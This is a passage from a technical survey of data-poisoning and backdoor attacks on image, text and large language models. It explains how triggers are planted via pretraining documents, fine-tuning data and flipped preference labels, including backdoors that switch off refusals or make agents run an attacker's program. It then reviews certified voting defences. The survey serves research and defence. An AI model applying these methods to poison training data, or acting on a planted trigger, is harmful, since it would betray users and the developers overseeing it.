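Dao and colleagues also attacked two text models. One was a small network that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, with 83,293 authors as clients. The attackers wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". The other was ALBERT, a compact language model already trained on general text. Its clients, 660,120 Twitter users, fine-tuned it to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. The trigger was a fixed sentence at the start of a tweet.

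Ten per cent of the clients were malicious, and they attacked for 200 rounds. The attack's success rate stayed above 95 per cent in both models and remained there for the 200 rounds after the attack ended. ALBERT's ordinary accuracy fell by more than three points when the attack began, then recovered, so an operator would have had only a brief warning.

These attackers poisoned all of their examples and scaled up their updates, so their results apply to model poisoning. Clipping stopped the same method on images and might well stop it here. The text experiments in TFLlib come closer to an attack that only poisons data, because attackers couldn't scale their updates. Chen and colleagues used film reviews and news articles, and several attacks kept a high success rate on both, so text models don't appear safer than image models.

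Neither benchmark covers large conversational models, and fine-tuning those adds a different risk. Organisations that jointly fine-tune a model on instructions and answers may take some examples from public or crowd-sourced collections. Someone who plants a trigger phrase in such a collection could poison the data of many honest clients without compromising any of them. Each client would then hold a small amount of the same poison, so an aggregation rule that compares clients with one another would have no outlier to remove.

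## Triggers and flipped labels in centrally held training data

Most organisations gather examples from websites, contractors and users into one dataset and train a single model on all of it, rather than using federated learning. The trainer, unlike a federated server, can inspect every example, but often doesn't know which examples came from the same person. An attacker can contribute a handful of examples among thousands or billions.

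### Two attacks from 2017

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumes an attacker with much more access than that. A customer pays a malicious company to train a network. The company may add examples, change the training settings or even write the parameters by hand. The customer can check only the finished model's accuracy on clean test images.

Gu and colleagues carried out their attack mostly by poisoning the training data. On handwritten digits, they tried all 90 pairings of a source and a target digit, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09 per cent of digits with the trigger were not classified as the target digit. However, some runs worked only after they changed the step size or batch size, which an attacker who just contributes data couldn't do.

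They then trained a road-sign detector with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. The detector classified between 90 and 94 per cent of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office that had a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. Average accuracy on clean signs hardly changed for two of the triggers. With the bomb, it fell by only 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent.

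In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied an attacker with less access, who knew neither the model nor the training data and could only add a few labelled photographs, as an insider on a data-collection team might. They attacked a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people.

The attacker pasted a pair of sunglasses, the trigger, onto photographs of various people and labelled them all with the name of one target person. With 57 such photographs in the training data, the network identified about 90 per cent of the faces wearing those sunglasses as the target. Making the network mistake one particular person for the target took only five slightly altered copies of a single photograph, and this worked in all ten trials. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed within about a third of a percentage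 point of the clean model's 97.8 per cent.

Fifty-seven photographs are about one in 10,000 of the whole dataset, but the average person in it has only about 470 pictures. The poison would therefore make up roughly a tenth of the pictures labelled with an average target's name, and somebody who looked through them could notice many strangers in sunglasses.

Making the trigger fainter can hide it, but the attack may then need more poisoned photographs. Chen and colleagues also blended the glasses into the training photographs at 20 per cent opacity, then tested the attack with the glasses at full opacity. With 57 poisoned photographs, purple sunglasses worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but a large pair of thin black frames worked only 7.25 per cent of the time. With 577, every pair they tried worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

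### Why networks learn a trigger quickly

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a trigger as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the real task. A trigger predicts the label more reliably than ordinary features do. Many dogs have pointed ears, for example, but so do cats, so examples with pointed ears push the same parameters in different directions, while examples with a trigger all push them the same way.

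*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the loss on clean and poisoned pictures separately. For all nine attacks tested, the loss on poisoned pictures fell much faster in the first few passes through the data, and it fell faster for stronger attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most cases. The exception was the small BadNets patch, which the network learned well in the end but more slowly than the clean pictures. The network probably learned it slowly because training software often crops and shifts pictures at random, which can damage a small patch.

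*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean examples end up with a loss as low as the poisoned ones. A trainer who tries to remove the poison by discarding whatever the model learns first therefore has no fixed cut-off that separates the two exactly.

The link between trigger and label is in the data, so the attack doesn't depend on a particular architecture. Any network that can detect the pattern lowers its loss by using it. But the number of examples needed varies. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks on a second face-recognition network, in which every layer except the last had been trained on clean data and frozen. A faint cartoon pattern needed 1,154 photographs to pass 90 per cent, compared with 230 on the first network, but a pattern of random noise needed only 11, about a tenth as many as before. Pretraining on clean data can therefore make a trigger harder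 or easier to plant, depending on which patterns the frozen layers detect.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. Its trigger is a feature that some pictures already share, such as a cloudy sky. The attacker needs to relabel nearly all the cloudy pictures, because each one that keeps its correct label weakens the link the model learns between clouds and the wrong label.

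### Hiding the trigger from the training data

A picture of a dog with a coloured square and the label "cat" looks wrong to anyone who sees it. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to plant a backdoor with neither a visible trigger nor a wrong label in the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to pictures of cats and leaves their label as "cat". The trained model then classifies dogs with the square as cats, even though no training picture contains the square.

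The attacker first trains a substitute model and works out which direction its parameters would have to move for it to classify a dog with a square as a cat. The attacker then adjusts the cat pictures so that ordinary training on them moves the parameters in roughly that direction. No pixel changes by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. Training on the poisoned pictures also changes the model, so the attacker retrains the substitute from time to time and readjusts the pictures.

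This attacker needs the computing power to train substitute models and, in these experiments, also had the victim's clean training data. Both are well beyond what Chen and colleagues assumed. The attacker also tailors the poisoned pictures to the substitute, which may differ from the victim's model. The table gives attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 with one per cent of the training pictures altered.

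| Substitute used to prepare the pictures | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim | 85.3 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| Four models of the other two architectures | 63.1 | 42.4 | 55.3 |

An attacker who guesses a single wrong architecture loses more than 40 points. Preparing the pictures on a mixture of architectures recovers much of that. The last row exaggerates the remaining loss, because Souri and colleagues skipped the retraining step for the mixtures. When they also skipped it for four substitutes with the right architecture, success on ResNet-18 was 74.8 per cent, so not knowing the architecture lowered success on that victim by only about 12 points.

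Results also varied a lot between pairs of classes, and the attack was much weaker with fewer altered pictures. When the attacker knew the architecture, the attack succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time with 250 altered pictures and 24.7 per cent with 50. An attacker who expects nobody to look at the data would do better with a visible trigger, which needs no substitute model.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

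A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text collected largely from the web. In earlier studies of poisoned pretraining, the attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker must supply more poisoned text to keep the same share, and the attack seems to get harder as models grow.

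Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice as much clean text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

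Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Its success was measured by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text.

Poisoning with 100 documents failed at every model size, while poisoning with 250 or 500 worked at every size. The table combines the paper's figures with approximate values read from Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs.

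| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was no harder to poison. The attacker in the earlier studies would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length to make up 0.1 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

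Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They also fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 80 per cent success on the language switch with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes.

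For that last experiment they fitted a curve to the attack success rate, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $b$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}$$

By this formula, about five extra poisoned examples offset a hundredfold increase in data. The fit is rough. The formula predicts 80 per cent success with 30 to 40 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed more. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit.

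### Why the number matters more than the share

A simplified calculation suggests where the pattern comes from. Take one parameter that responds only to the trigger and raises the score of the attacker's chosen output. Training uses batches of $B$ examples with step size $\eta$, and $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives the attacker's output when it sees the trigger. Only the poisoned examples move this parameter, so an average step moves it by $\eta\,(b/n)(1-p)$. One pass through the data takes $n/B$ steps. While $p$ is still small, the total movement is therefore about

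$$\frac{n}{B}\cdot\eta\,\frac{b}{n} = \frac{\eta\, b}{B}$$

and the size of the dataset cancels out. Extra clean data makes each step's push weaker on average but adds steps in the same proportion.

The formula also predicts that a smaller learning rate requires more poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. The formula is right about the direction, but it predicts a 16-fold increase and the actual increase was 4.5-fold.

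In real models, clean examples change some of the same parameters as poisoned ones, so clean training between poisoned examples can undo some of their effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer Michael in German but not to do this on control prompts. With 500 poisoned examples, the behaviour weakened once clean data had diluted them to less than one per batch of 128. With 1,500, it survived at every dilution tested, and its highest rate in each run was between 42 and 62 per cent, even with 400,000 clean examples.

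Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, one model hardly learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned examples alone and needed clean ones as well. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters, offers a reason. Clean examples teach the model when to behave normally, and if poisoned examples outnumber them, the backdoor stops being hidden. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but it commonly did with about 1,000 or more.

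### Harder behaviours need more poison

The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" across dataset sizes, but it varies greatly with the task. Training a model to produce gibberish took 250 documents, while the tool calls in *SilentCall* took about 1,000 examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) varied the trigger by requiring several phrases to appear together. With nine required phrases, the model in some runs hadn't learned the rule after 10,000 examples, and with ten, this was true of most runs.

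The 2025 study also left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, though its evidence suggested it would not. After the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model had learned to answer German questions in English, the trigger almost never made it switch to German. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor a lot. However, this correction is unusually direct, because the trainer has to know which behaviour to discourage.

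Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder case in which they poisoned only the pretraining text, then used entirely clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run the attacker's program. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name and would appear in the victim's own request. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion.

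Requiring only one success in 32 tries is a lenient test, since an agent that obeys the trigger 8 per cent of the time will pass it on 93 per cent of prompts. The result is still serious, because one success can give the attacker control of the victim's computer. The attack also used a lot of poison, as 0.1 per cent of this corpus is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents only with the weaker of their two triggers, a rare string of symbols, and success fell from 20.0 per cent to 1.4 per cent in a single run. The finding about 250 documents therefore doesn't hold for this attack, at least with that trigger.

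The way the documents were written had a larger effect than Souly and colleagues' experiments could show. The 92.7 per cent figure came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, compared with 3.2 per cent for documents that showed example conversations following the rule. Prose is also harder to filter out, because it looks like any other technical text.

None of these studies pretrained a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the largest current models are much bigger. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison one of those, though the results so far don't suggest that size protects a model.

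An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this is the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines adding text to other people's pages, which doesn't require owning a website. It follows the added text through web crawling and the cleaning that developers do before training.

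### Swapping preferred and rejected answers

Developers also train language models on human preferences. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and marks one as better. An attacker can flip this label by marking the worse answer instead. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) studies a malicious training platform that swaps the two answers in some or all pairs on a chosen topic. An individual annotator can do the same to the pairs they receive, without writing any text or knowing anything about the model. To plant a trigger, the attacker must also get the trigger phrase into the prompts.

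In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these pairs to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) explains that DPO turns preference learning into supervised learning, so the language model trains directly on the swapped pairs.

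DPO's loss for one pair is $-\ln \sigma(\beta m)$. The margin $m$ measures how much more the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than it did before this training, $\beta$ is a setting, and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. Suppose that somebody swaps a share $q$ of many similar pairs. By the majority argument, the model settles where it gives the honest choice a probability of $1-q$, which means

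$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 22 if the attacker swaps 10 per cent of the pairs, 4 at 40 per cent, and zero at 50 per cent. Without a trigger, the attacker must swap about half the pairs on a topic to reverse a clear preference, though fewer swaps weaken it. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs concern medical advice, 501 swaps would be a majority of the pairs on that topic but only about 0.5 per cent of the dataset.

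An attacker who can choose which labels to flip may do better. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that in a simplified version of DPO, flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by the same amount throughout training. An attacker who knows how the model represents the answers could therefore plan the flips in advance. In a real language model, the change depends on the current parameters, which makes planning harder. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need many of them. It also cites a 2026 attack that flips the labels of only a small, carefully selected subset of existing pairs.

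Attacks that use a trigger need less poisoned data. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier trigger attacks steered models by poisoning between 1 and 5 per cent of the preference data. One of these is Rando and Tramèr's attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), in which a secret phrase switches off a model's refusals. Souly and colleagues criticise such studies because they often report a percentage without varying the amount of clean data. It's therefore unclear whether an attacker would have to poison the same percentage of a dataset ten times the size, or only the same number of pairs.

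The training method also affects how far a learned preference changes what the model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 per cent of the pairs used for DPO favoured answers hostile to AI whenever the prompt concerned AI. After training, one model preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7 per cent of pairs, up from 6.5, and another in 99.6 per cent, up from 1.3. But the models wrote hostile answers of their own much less consistently.

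A likely reason is that DPO rewards only the gap between the probabilities of two answers. Suppose the hostile answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the friendly one with one in a thousand. If training cuts the friendly answer to one in a billion and leaves the hostile one unchanged, the hostile answer becomes a thousand times more likely than the friendly one, but the model is no more likely to write it than before. Poisoning RLHF faces a different obstacle, because the flipped labels must first distort the reward model, and the language model must then produce the kind of answer that the reward model overrates before it can learn to repeat it.

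### What plain pooling does to each attack

Training on pooled data minimises the unweighted average loss over all examples. The majority argument therefore applies to the whole dataset, and collecting more correctly labelled data weakens a label flip. If an attacker relabels 250 threes as eights and the dataset has 250 correctly labelled threes, the model gives "3" and "8" equal probability on a typical three. With 25,000 correctly labelled threes, the probability of "8" falls to about 1 per cent.

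When training data is pooled, honest examples outweigh flipped labels, but they don't contradict a pattern that only the attacker uses. Adding more honest examples therefore does little against a rare trigger, unless some of them happen to include the trigger or teach the model to avoid the triggered behaviour in general, as the German questions with English answers did.

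## Voting among models trained on separate data

A trainer who holds all the data can use partition voting, which splits the data among separate models and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can then change only one vote, however strongly it affects the model trained on it.

### Splitting, training and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a defence with a proof. It works in three steps:

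1. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each example into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by $k$ decides which of $k$ parts the example joins. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. With 25 parts, a picture whose pixels sum to 10,007 goes to part 7.
2. The trainer trains one model on each part, with no contact between the models.
3. Each model votes on every new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

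The hash must depend only on the example. If the trainer assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one example would move every later one to a different part and could change all the models. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

### Deriving the certificate

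Suppose that class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes and a rival class $c'$ gets $n_{c'}$. Adding or removing one example changes one part, so it changes at most one model. At worst, that model switches from $c$ to $c'$, which narrows the gap by two votes. After $r$ such changes, $c$ has at least $n_c - r$ votes and $c'$ has at most $n_{c'} + r$. Class $c$ still wins if

$$n_c - r \ge n_{c'} + r + t, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r \le \frac{n_c - n_{c'} - t}{2}$$

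where $t$ is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the largest whole number $r$ that satisfies this for every rival.

If 25 models split their votes 17, 6 and 2 among three classes, the gap between the top two is 11 and the certificate is 5. Five altered votes leave the winner ahead by at least 12 to 11, but a sixth could make it 11 to 12. The proof doesn't depend on what the poisoned examples look like or how much the attacker knows. With $k$ models, even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than $k/2$ changes, so 25 models never give a certificate above 12.

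The trainer can use this without a clean copy of the data. If the 17–6–2 vote came from data with up to five inserted examples, removing them couldn't change the result either. Clean data would then have produced the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

Each certificate covers one input, which may contain a trigger. If models trained on clean data would vote 17–6–2 for "stop sign" on a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square, no five poisoned examples can change the prediction for that photograph. But if the square already causes errors in models trained on clean data, the vote may be close and the certificate small.

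### Why a flipped label can count twice

Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the number of examples added or removed. Relabelling a three as an eight removes the pair (picture, "3") and adds the pair (picture, "8"), so it counts as two changes. If the hash uses the label, the two pairs may fall into different parts, and one flip then alters two models. In that case, a certificate of five changes covers only two flips.

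A hash that ignores the label avoids this, because the picture stays in the same part when its label is flipped. The sum of pixel values is one such hash, and using it means that a certificate of five covers five flips.

Levine and Feizi also designed a variant specifically for label flipping, SS-DPA (SS stands for semi-supervised). It sorts the pictures by their pixels and assigns them to the parts in turn, which makes the parts equal in size. This is safe because an attacker who can only change labels can't alter the pictures or their order. For the same reason, every model can also learn from all the pictures without their labels, while using only the labels from its own part.

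The guarantee for SS-DPA lapses if the attacker can add or alter pictures, so it offers no proof against an ordinary pixel trigger.

### How much poison the vote provably withstands

The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the attack size at which half of the test pictures are still correctly classified and certified. "Any change" means examples added or removed.

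| Dataset | Attack | Parts | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Any change | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Any change | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| MNIST | Label flips | 3,000 | 645 | 93.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any change | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any change | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
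| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| Road signs | Any change | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Road signs | Label flips | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

A model can learn something about handwritten digits from 20 examples, so the training data can be split among thousands of voting models. Photographs are harder to learn, and a guarantee against nine changes to 50,000 training pictures covers changes to only about one picture in 5,600. Even that guarantee lowers accuracy a lot.

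Splitting the training data into more parts raises the highest possible certificate but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered the median certificate, because the vote then classified barely half the pictures correctly even without an attack. But 250 parts did better against larger attacks. With 20 changes to the training data, 250 parts certified 34.0 per cent of test pictures, compared with 19.4 per cent for 50 parts.

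The label-flipping results on CIFAR-10 are much better because the models learn visual features from all 50,000 pictures and need labels only for a simple final layer. A thousand models, each trained with about 50 labels, still classified 89 per cent of test pictures correctly by voting.

Levine and Feizi tested an extreme case of this on a set containing only ones and sevens. They first used a program to divide the unlabelled pictures into two clusters, then gave each of 13,007 models a single label. Each label is effectively a vote on which cluster contains the ones. The result was 95.5 per cent accurate, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8 per cent of the labels. This is close to one half, the limit that the majority argument sets for any method.

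### Overlapping parts, run-offs and random samples

Later work improved the certificates by using information that a simple vote count ignores. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the models' training sets overlap. The trainer splits the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, giving each part to $d$ of them. Each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data, and each example reaches $1/k$ of the models.

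With $k = 25$ and $d = 4$, there are 100 models, and a poisoned example can affect four of them. In the worst case it moves the gap by eight votes out of 100, the same share as two out of 25. But if one of those four models already votes for the rival, the example can move the gap by at most six. The certificate checks this for every small part and adds up the largest possible losses. The method raised the share of certified test pictures by up to 3.05 points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on road signs, but it requires training $d$ times as many models.

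*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) makes better use of models that vote for neither of the top two classes. In a second round, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. If both models in the last group of the 17–6–2 example score the leader above the runner-up, the leader wins the run-off 19 to 6, and six altered votes can't reverse the result.

The full certificate must also cover other attacks. An attacker could take votes from the runner-up so that the third class enters the run-off instead, then make that class win. The certificate of six therefore holds only if the leader would beat the third class just as clearly. Rezaei and colleagues also rule out attacks that eliminate the leader in the first round.

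Run-off voting raised the share of test pictures certified by up to 4.73 percentage points over a simple vote, with no extra training. Training on 250 parts of CIFAR-10 took about three hours, compared with 47.3 hours for overlapping parts with $d = 16$. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly, because the run-off uses the outputs of models that are unreliable on that picture.

Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over overlapping parts, but these come mainly from training many models on each part and averaging their scores. The largest gain looks like an outlier. Increasing the number of models per part from 16 to 32 raised the certified share on CIFAR-10 against 20 changes from 27.5 to 47.6 per cent, but on road signs the certified share rose only from 58.0 to 58.4 per cent.

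Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for it that works with any training method, including one that isn't repeatable. They trained 1,000 models on 100 random MNIST digits each and certified 91.1 per cent of test pictures against 100 poisoned examples. If 100 of 60,000 examples are poisoned, about 85 per cent of such samples contain none of them:

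$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{60{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.85$$

So only about 15 per cent of the models can change their vote, and a class that leads by more than about 31 percentage points is safe.

Because the trainer can't train a model on every possible sample, the votes are estimates and the guarantee has a small chance of error, 0.1 per cent in these experiments. Wang and colleagues report that fixed parts also do better on CIFAR-10, certifying more than 46 per cent of pictures against ten poisoned examples, while bagging certifies less than 40 per cent. The comparison slightly understates bagging's performance, because its certificate counts an altered example as one change instead of two.

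All of these figures assume that the attacker can choose different poisoned examples for each test picture. In reality, one set has to work on all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, instead compute how many predictions a single attack could change at once. The difference is small when only one example is altered. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, Wang and colleagues certified 67.9 per cent of pictures separately and 68.8 per cent jointly.

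### Splitting by date

A certificate that holds only up to a set number of poisoned examples is little help if the attacker can keep posting more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore split the data by date. They train each model on the last few periods of data available at the time, and the most recent models vote.

If each model uses two months of data and an attacker is active for three, the poison can reach at most four models, however many examples the attacker adds. The guarantee requires that attackers can't backdate their examples, which is realistic for a news site that records when it publishes each headline. The guarantee gives little protection against an attacker who posts a few examples every month for years.

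### Beyond the certificate, on 1.28 million pictures

Certificates assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. Real attacks usually need more, so a vote may protect against far more poison than its certificate guarantees. Wang and Feizi (2023) measured this in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using ImageNet's 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

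The attack used a fixed trigger, a black square in the centre of randomly chosen training pictures, and labelled all of those pictures as one class. The square was either 16 pixels wide or a single pixel. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | One model | Vote of 4 | Vote of 16 | Poisoned pictures per model, with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large square | 32 | 70.3 | 56.9 | 22.5 | 2 |
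| Large square | 128 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 83.5 | 8 |
| Large square | 384 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 24 |
| One pixel | 384 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 24 |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 80 |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9 | 66.9 | 2.1 | 240 |

A vote among sixteen models can never be certified against more than eight poisoned pictures, yet it almost completely blocked an attack that used 1,281 pictures with the one-pixel trigger. Against the large square trigger, the vote helped with 32 poisoned pictures but made almost no difference with 384.

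Splitting the data doesn't change the percentage of poison. If 0.1 per cent of the whole dataset is poisoned, so is about 0.1 per cent of each part. Voting still helps because, at a fixed percentage, an attack becomes less successful as the dataset shrinks. Wang and Feizi call this poisoning overfitting. A model that sees only two pictures with the square can memorise them without learning that the square predicts the label. The large square is so easy to learn that 24 examples were enough for a model to learn it.

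Their results also allow a rough test of whether the attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned pictures per model. For the one-pixel trigger, it nearly does. Dividing 1,281 poisoned pictures among three models or 3,843 among nine gives each model about 427, and the attack succeeded 15.5 and 16.9 per cent of the time respectively, although each of the nine models had a third as much data as each of the three. For the large square, the amount of clean data mattered too. With 32 poisoned pictures per model, the attack succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time with four models, but only 70.3 per cent with one model trained on everything. Against a trigger like that, splitting the data loses some of the protection it provides, because each model also has less clean data.

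### What the vote costs, and how to choose the number of models

Wang and Feizi also divided the width of each layer by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of models. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so $k$ narrow models should take about as long to run as one model of the original width.

| Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model trained on one part | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures |
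|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | – | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 3.3 hours | 32 seconds |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Training became faster, but classification took up to eight times as long, partly because the last layer has to score 1,000 classes no matter how narrow the rest of the network is. The loss of accuracy is a much bigger problem. With 16 models, accuracy fell from 52.5 to 18.3 per cent, which would make the classifier useless for most purposes. When the right class only had to be among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.0 to 83.2 per cent.

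Wang and Feizi recommend choosing $k$ by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples that one model needs to reach an acceptable accuracy. If 320,000 pictures are enough, a dataset of 1.28 million supports four models. The trainer can check this by training one model on a quarter of the data before training the other three.

This rule assumes that a vote is only slightly more accurate than the individual models, which is true in the table but not always elsewhere. On MNIST, a vote among 3,000 models that were right half the time was 93.4 per cent accurate. A trainer with an easy task may therefore be able to use many more models than the rule allows.

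The same ratio appears in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). The conjecture is that if accurate predictions require $n$ clean examples, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. The paper proves this in several cases. If it holds generally, splitting the data into about $N/n$ parts is the best possible defence up to a constant factor, as long as each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible. The most promising way to improve the defence is then to find models that need fewer examples, as SS-DPA did by learning from unlabelled pictures.

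The choice of hash matters more once the attack is larger than the certificate covers. An attacker who could steer examples into chosen parts would concentrate them on just enough models to win the vote. If the hash is a plain sum of pixel values, changing a few pixels might be enough to steer an example. Wang and Feizi multiply each pixel by a random weight before summing, so an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't predict where an example will go.

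### Voting among clients

Federated clients already hold separate data, so their models can vote without a hash to divide it. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), three clients each trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, to detect malicious network traffic. The server combined the trees into one forest of 300 and took the majority vote. One client flipped some of its labels between "attack" and "benign".

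| Labels flipped by one client | Accuracy of that client's model | Accuracy of the combined forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The flipped labels damaged the attacker's own model but left the combined one almost unchanged, because the 200 trees from honest clients outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. Each client gets only the votes of its own trees, however many poisoned examples it has. Two malicious clients out of three, however, would have had a majority of the votes.

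Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could spot the attacker by testing every client's model on the same held-out data. That might work for heavy label flipping, but with 20 per cent of labels flipped the drop in accuracy is barely visible, and a model with a well-made backdoor would pass the test.

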